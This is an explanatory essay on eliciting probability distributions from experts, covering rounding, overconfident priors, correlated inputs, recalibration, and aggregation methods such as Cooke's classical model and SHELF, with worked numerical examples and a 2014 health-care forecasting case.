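Most people state probabilities in multiples of five or ten percent, and this rounding alone worsens their scores only slightly. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to the nearest 0.1 raises the expected Brier score by about 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coarser rounding does more harm. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded forecasts from the geopolitical tournament to a handful of categories like those that intelligence analysts express in words. This worsened the scores, especially for the best forecasters.

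An answer of 50% is more troublesome, because it may not be a probability. Fujii and colleagues counted "fifty-fifty chance" among the numerical phrases that people don't ordinarily mean literally. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued that many respondents say 50% to mean that they have no idea, and found that they did so more often when they had to come up with their own number than when they chose from a printed scale. If someone whose knowledge supports a probability of 0.1 says 50% for this reason, her expected Brier score rises by 0.16, nearly 200 times the average increase from rounding to tenths. The US Health and Retirement Study asks some people who answer 50% whether they mean that both outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure.

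Language models also change their answers when a question is asked differently, as they did between the two interfaces in *Probability Contracts*. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities of logically related statements, such as a claim and its negation. Fujii and colleagues had similarly paired a percentage with its remainder. A model's probabilities often contradicted one another, and the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

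## What does a biased distribution do to a model, and which repairs work?

People often elicit a distribution to use it in a model. For example, an engineer's distribution for a valve's failure rate goes into a calculation of accident risk. A scientist's distribution for an unknown quantity may become a prior distribution, the starting point of a statistical model before any data are added. The calculation doesn't correct for the expert's errors, and its output can be further off than the expert was.

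### An expert who is too sure

Suppose an expert uses a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 for the average concentration of a pollutant in a lake, but her knowledge warrants a standard deviation of 2. A single measurement then gives 16, and the method's errors also have a standard deviation of 2. The authorities must act if the true concentration is above 14.

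Bayes' rule weights each source by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. With the prior she stated, the weights are 1 and 1/4, so the updated mean is (10 × 1 + 16 × 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 11.2.

| | Stated prior | Warranted prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation before the measurement | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on the measurement | 20% | 50% |
| Updated mean | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Updated standard deviation | 0.89 | 1.41 |
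| Chance that the concentration exceeds 14 | 0.1% | 24% |

Her standard deviation was wrong by a factor of two, and the chance that matters to the authorities is wrong by a factor of more than 200. The updated standard deviation is also smaller than the one she started with, although the measurement conflicted with her prior. In this kind of model, new data always narrow the distribution, however badly they fit the prior.

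An analyst can catch some of these errors by checking how surprising the measurement is under the stated prior. A reading at least 6 away from 10 should occur less than 1% of the time, so such a reading is a good reason to go back to the expert before updating.

*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, by Falconer, Frank and colleagues, points out that the prior matters most when data are scarce. Twenty independent measurements averaging 16 would give updated means of 15.0 and 15.7 under the two priors, and the chance of exceeding 14 would then be above 99% under either. But people usually ask an expert because data are scarce. The paper gives the example of a company that wants the probability that its new security system will fail. A break-in would supply only one observation, and the company would then change the system, so even that observation would be little help in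 predicting the future.

### Ten small errors in the same direction

Suppose a model adds up ten independent costs. The expert gets every standard deviation right, but each of her distributions is half a standard deviation too low. If each cost has a standard deviation of 1, the total is too low by 10 × 0.5 = 5. The standard deviation of the total is only √10, or 3.16, because independent errors partly cancel. The total is therefore too low by 1.6 of its standard deviations.

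A 90% range for a single cost would still contain the truth 86% of the time, and hardly anyone would notice the fault. A 90% range for the total would contain the truth only 53% of the time. With a hundred costs, the estimated total would be too low by five standard deviations.

If every standard deviation is half what it should be but nothing is shifted, the standard deviation of the total is also half what it should be. A 90% range then contains the truth 59% of the time, whether there is one cost or a hundred. In a large sum, a small shift shared by all the inputs can therefore make the total's range less reliable than severe overprecision would. Shifts in different directions mostly cancel.

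Real cost estimates can go wrong by far more than this. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1976 article by E. C. Capen of the oil company ARCO, who had seen two full risk analyses of the same project, done by the same people a few months apart. The two cost distributions didn't overlap. Capen's explanation was that people allow for the events they can foresee, while much of the uncertainty comes from events they can't.

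Careful elicitation takes a lot of time, so analysts try to reserve it for the inputs that matter. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a screening method from the European Food Safety Authority. The analyst gets a quick estimate and a rough margin for every input, runs the model with all inputs at their estimates, and then moves one input at a time to the ends of its margin. Inputs that barely change the output keep their rough distributions. The method makes sense for errors in spread, but it could miss a bias that the inputs share. In the example of the ten costs, moving one cost by a standard deviation changes the total by only a third of the total's standard deviation, so each cost looks unimportant.

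### What the fitted curve adds

The choice of curve to fit to a respondent's fractiles hardly matters in the middle, but it can determine the tails. Take the respondent who gave a city's population quartiles of 600,000 and 1,100,000 and a 1% chance of exceeding three million. Suppose the questioner had asked only for the quartiles and then fitted one of two standard curves exactly to them:

| Source of the distribution | Median | Chance of more than 3 million | Chance of a negative population |
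| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own fractiles | 800,000 | 1 in 100 | none |
| Lognormal curve (skewed to the right) | 812,000 | 1 in 550 | none |
| Normal curve (symmetrical) | 850,000 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 90 |

A model that depends on the average population would give similar results with any of these, but a model of whether the city's water supply could fail would give different results, because they depend on a part of the curve that the respondent never mentioned.

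Some models replace the curve with three values, commonly the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 fractiles with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. For a normal distribution, this makes the standard deviation about 9% too small, on top of any overprecision in the fractiles.

### Inputs that move together

The ten costs were independent. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018) explain in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* that two quantities are independent for an expert if learning one wouldn't change what she believes about the other. If she would raise her estimate for concrete after hearing that steel had turned out expensive, the two costs are dependent, and a model that treats them as independent misrepresents her beliefs.

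The analyst can ask the expert directly about the dependence between two quantities. In one method that O'Hagan describes, the expert states the probability that the quantities will both be above their medians or both below. If they are independent, this probability is 0.5. If she says 0.6 and the analyst links the quantities with the standard model, their correlation is about 0.31.

That modest correlation makes a sum much more uncertain. If it holds between every pair of the ten costs, the variance of the total is 10 + 90 × 0.31, or about 38, instead of 10. The standard deviation nearly doubles, and a 90% range that ignores the correlation contains the true total only about 60% of the time. In a difference, such as revenue minus cost, a positive correlation makes the result more certain.

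Experts find such questions hard. Werner and colleagues list several known errors, including confusing the probability of *X* given *Y* with that of *Y* given *X*, and overestimating a conditional probability when one event seems to cause the other. O'Hagan adds that there is hardly any research on which questions about two quantities people answer most reliably. He prefers to restate the problem so that the quantities are independent. For example, a questioner who wants to know the costs of steel and concrete could ask about general inflation and how far each material's cost will depart from it.

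### The Stanford interview

In the 1970s, consultants at the Stanford Research Institute developed a structured interview to prevent biases while the expert is still answering. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described how they worked, and Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, set out the procedure in detail. It has five phases:

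1. The interviewer explains the purpose and asks what the expert might gain or lose from her answer. A product manager may fear that her bosses will treat a sales forecast as a promise, so he points out that a distribution commits her to nothing.
2. They define the quantity so exactly that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking for clarification.
3. The interviewer draws out what she knows. He names an extreme value, asks her to imagine that it has already happened, and has her explain how it came about.
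4. He obtains the probabilities with a wheel that has an orange and a blue sector. Would she rather bet that sales will be at most 1,400 units, or that the pointer will stop on orange? He changes the size of the orange sector until she can't choose, and its share of the wheel is her probability.
5. He fits a curve, shows her what it implies and tests it with further bets.

In the fourth phase, the interviewer avoids starting with a likely value because it would become an anchor. He asks about five to ten values in no particular order and plots the answers out of the interviewee's sight, since she might otherwise try to keep them on a smooth curve.

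The last phase can reveal that a stated distribution implies something the expert doesn't believe. In one of Staël von Holstein and Matheson's examples, an expert's curve for the average time between failures of a component gave a 17% chance to the range from 105 to 110 hours and no chance to anything longer. The specification called for 110 hours, so the engineers had no reason to aim higher. Even so, most experts who saw this implication would want to leave some chance of exceeding the specification.

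An interview usually takes 30 to 90 minutes. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advised against replacing the interviewer with a questionnaire or a computer program unless the expert had plenty of practice, because they found the resulting distributions nearly always too narrow. Their advice came from years of consulting and experiments on particular biases. There is some evidence for the individual steps, but this is weaker support than a trial of the whole interview would be.

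Capen tested a few simpler remedies on oil engineers, who gave ranges for the answers to ten factual questions. Their ranges typically missed about 6.8 of the ten answers, whatever probability he asked for. He told one group of 143 about this mistake beforehand and urged them to avoid it. Their 90% ranges still missed 5.5 answers, when they should have missed one. In two other groups, each person gave both a 50% and a 90% range for every question, and the 90% ranges missed 5.0 and 4.1 answers.

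Breaking the question into parts looked more promising. Capen had people estimate the number of beans in a jar of 951. When people gave 90% ranges for the total directly, only 12 of 33 ranges included the true number. Three other people gave ranges for the jar's length, width, height and packing density, then combined them by computer simulation, and all three of the resulting ranges included it. Three people is a very small sample, but if their ranges had been no more reliable than the direct ones, all three would have included the true number only about 5% of the time.

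### Reconciling one person's answers

When a person's answers contradict one another, the analyst has to reconcile them. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared this to surveying, where the measured angles and distances never quite fit together and the surveyor adjusts them all slightly until they do. The analyst can likewise look for the coherent set of probabilities that minimizes the sum of squared changes to the answers.

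If a person gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3, the second answer implies 0.7 for the event, and averaging the two gives a reconciled value of 0.65. Another person gave probabilities for five possible causes of his own death that added up to 0.83. Sharing the missing 0.17 equally adds 0.034 to each. If he also says how sure he is of each number, the analyst can make the largest adjustments to those he is least sure of.

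The method is most useful when the questioner deliberately asks extra questions. In another of Lindley and colleagues' examples, someone puts the probability of a major energy crisis in the next decade at 0.7. He also puts it at 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy arrive and 0.8 if they don't, and he thinks their arrival is as likely as not. These last answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the errors in his three probabilities of a crisis are independent and have equal variance, the indirect figure has half the variance of the direct one and should get twice the weight. The reconciled probability is 0.67, with a third of the variance of his first answer.

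His errors are unlikely to be independent, as Lindley and colleagues acknowledge, because he will have thought about the same facts each time. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance falls only to (1 + 2*ρ*)/3 of the original, which is two thirds when *ρ* is 0.5 and 87% when it is 0.8. Reconciliation also leaves any shared bias in place. If all his answers are too low, the compromise between them is too low as well.

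### Correcting the expert from her record

An analyst needs some outside knowledge of an expert to remove a consistent bias from her estimates. In statistical recalibration, this knowledge comes from her past estimates of quantities whose true values are now known. Falconer and colleagues trace the technique to a 1982 paper by Lindley. They also describe a 2020 version by Perälä and colleagues, which fits a flexible statistical model to an expert's past errors and uses it to correct her new estimates.

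In a basic version, the analyst takes each past quantity, subtracts the expert's mean from the true value and divides by her stated standard deviation. He then needs only the average and standard deviation of the results, which are 0 and 1 if she is unbiased and has stated the right spread. If the average is 0.5, he should raise her means by half a stated standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2, he should double her stated ones. In the lake example, doubling would restore the chance of exceeding 14 from 0.1% to 24%.

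Those two numbers are uncertain. With 20 past cases and an estimated factor of 2, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.9. A single factor may also be too crude, since the distributions given by Alpert and Raiffa's students needed more stretching in the tails than in the middle. Falconer and colleagues note that the technique is impossible without a record of past cases, which many experts on rare events don't have.

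Savage's warning about experts who adjust their answers in advance applies here too. Suppose the lake expert hears that her ranges are too narrow and widens her standard deviation to 2. The analyst, relying on her old record, then doubles it to 4. The updated mean is now 14.8 and the chance of exceeding 14 is 67%, nearly three times the warranted figure. Recalibration is therefore safest when the analyst and the expert agree on who will make the correction, or when the expert's record is recent enough to reflect how she answers now.

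### Averaging several experts

Analysts who consult several experts usually need one distribution from them. The simplest method is to average the experts' probabilities with equal weights. Suppose two experts each state a standard deviation of 1 for the lake, with means of 10 and 14. The average of their distributions has a mean of 12 and a 25% chance of exceeding 14. Its standard deviation is 2.2, because it includes the experts' disagreement as well as their stated uncertainty.

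Averaging the fractiles instead gives the same mean of 12, but the standard deviation stays at 1 and the chance of exceeding 14 is only 2%. If both experts are overprecise, averaging the probabilities partly makes up for it, but averaging the fractiles doesn't. Neither method helps if the experts agree and are both wrong.

This is one reason to choose experts with different backgrounds. *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982) cites a review which concluded that groups outperform individuals by a wider margin when their members' opinions are more diverse. It adds that badly informed members can pull a group away from good estimates.

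Sometimes it's better not to combine the experts' distributions. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) treats the choice as dependent on the problem. If one expert's distribution would lead the authorities to clean up the lake and the other's wouldn't, they may learn more from running the model once with each distribution than from running it with a single average.

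### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts answer the questions of interest and also seed questions from the same field, whose answers the questioner knows but the experts don't. For each one they usually state the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 fractiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

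The calibration score measures how far the observed shares *s*ᵢ are from the intended shares *p*ᵢ. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* Σᵢ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

and looks up the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by luck, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an expert whose results luck can't explain.

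The information score rewards narrow distributions. For each question the analyst sets an overall range that covers all the experts' answers, and works out the share *u*ᵢ of that range that each of an expert's four intervals takes up. Her score is the average over the questions of

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ)

which is zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the range and rises as she concentrates it. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if her calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff.

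Here is how three invented experts would fare on 20 seed questions if the overall range always ran from 0 to 100 and each expert's fractiles were always equally far apart:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical fractiles | 20, 50, 80 | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
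| Information score | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 61% | 39% | 0 |

C's information score is five times A's, but her calibration score is several thousand times smaller. Calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value half the time can't make up for it by making them narrow. The information score mainly matters for choosing between experts who are all reasonably well calibrated.

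Luck also strongly affects the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is a test probability, so it is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, one will get at least twice the other's weight about half the time, and at least five times the other's weight about a fifth of the time. Adding seed questions makes it easier to identify bad experts but doesn't make the weights of good ones more equal. Weighting all experts equally avoids this arbitrariness but gives C as much influence as A.

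### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

As with recalibration, testing the weights on the same seed questions that determined them would make the method look better than it is. Cross-validation avoids this by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the combined distribution. According to O'Hagan, analyses by Cooke and Goossens in 2008 and by Cooke and colleagues in 2014 found that performance weights did better than equal weights. He considers these analyses the closest anyone has come to testing a whole elicitation method with real experts.

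They leave open whether the advantage carries over to the questions the experts were hired to answer, which, unlike seed questions, have no known answers. A toxicologist may do well on published measurements and badly on a chemical that nobody has studied. O'Hagan also doubts that people can state the 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles reliably. When he asked participants in a training course how long a taxi journey to Heathrow might take, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for a value they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. O'Hagan helped to develop a rival method, but readers can judge these objections on their merits.

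In a passage that Sono reproduces, Savage said that choosing experts by their past success often has much to recommend it when experience with them is extensive, but is "silly" when that experience is meagre. Twenty seed questions fall between these cases. They are enough to identify an expert as poorly calibrated as C, but not to rank A and B confidently. The case for dropping the worst-calibrated experts, or sharply reducing their weight, is therefore stronger than the case for fine distinctions among the rest.

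### Letting the experts talk

Experts in Cooke's method don't discuss their answers, so one who has overlooked an important study won't hear about it from the others. Discussion can fix that, but it can also let a confident speaker sway the group, or lead the experts to agree with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Several methods aim to keep the benefit of discussion while avoiding these problems.

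In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, for two or more rounds. The analyst averages the final distributions. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt to use the method for probabilities failed because the experts had not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a two-round version with more emphasis on conversation. The experts first research the question and answer privately. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the differences, the experts revise their answers privately, and the analyst combines them with equal weights or weights based on seed questions. O'Hagan notes that published examples hadn't asked for formal probabilities, although the protocol allows them.

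The Sheffield method, known as SHELF, ends in a joint judgement instead of an average. Each of four to eight experts first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles. Starting with the extremes makes them consider the full range before they settle on a best guess. The facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts explain their reasons, using a dossier of evidence they have all read. They must then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if their own views still differ. O'Hagan reports that in his experience they have always managed this.

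However, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and O'Hagan says nobody knows which of these methods is the most accurate. A proper comparison would randomly assign many real experts to different methods, repeat this for many quantities and wait for the true values.

### From five experts to a national forecast

In July 2014, O'Hagan led a SHELF workshop for a British government project on the demand for health care in 2035. The project needed the number of long-term physical conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, that people aged 85 and over would have in that year. Instead of asking for this number, the organisers split it into three factors:

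number in 2035 = rate per thousand people in 2012 × (1 + *X*/100) × thousands of people aged 85 and over in 2035

The first factor came from existing data and the third from official population projections. Only *X*, the percentage change in the rate, required expert judgment. The five experts included an epidemiologist, a director of public health and a statistician who modelled chronic disease.

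The experts spent the morning on training, a practice question and the evidence, and turned to *X* in the afternoon. Their private answers differed widely. After the discussion, O'Hagan chose three values of *X* and asked what probability the impartial observer would give to *X* being above or below each one. He switched from fractiles to probabilities so that the experts would think afresh instead of bargaining over their medians.

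The experts settled on a 0.2 probability that the rate would rise by more than 4%. This looked low, since only one of them had privately given it less than 0.25. A group that ends up more certain than its members were may have talked itself into agreement. When challenged, the experts had reasons for keeping the figure, but O'Hagan admits that the written record omits them, so readers can't judge them.

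The software then fitted curves to the three probabilities. The experts rejected a symmetrical one and accepted a lognormal curve that starts at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this curve rules out any larger fall in the rate, but the experts thought the possibility small enough to ignore.

To produce the forecast, an analyst can draw a value at random from each of the three distributions, multiply the three values and repeat thousands of times. Errors in *X* carry over to the forecast. If the experts' distribution is two percentage points too low, the forecast number of conditions is about 2% too low. If the probability of a rise above 4% should have been 0.3 instead of 0.2, a planner who provides for a 4% rise will fall short in three cases out of ten instead of the two she expected. Because the curve stops at −2%, no simulation includes a medical advance that cuts the rate by 5%.

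The project treated the three factors as independent, but treatments that keep sick people alive for longer could increase both the number of people over 85 and the share of them who are ill. If so, very high numbers are more likely than the model implies, even if the experts' distribution for *X* is exactly right.
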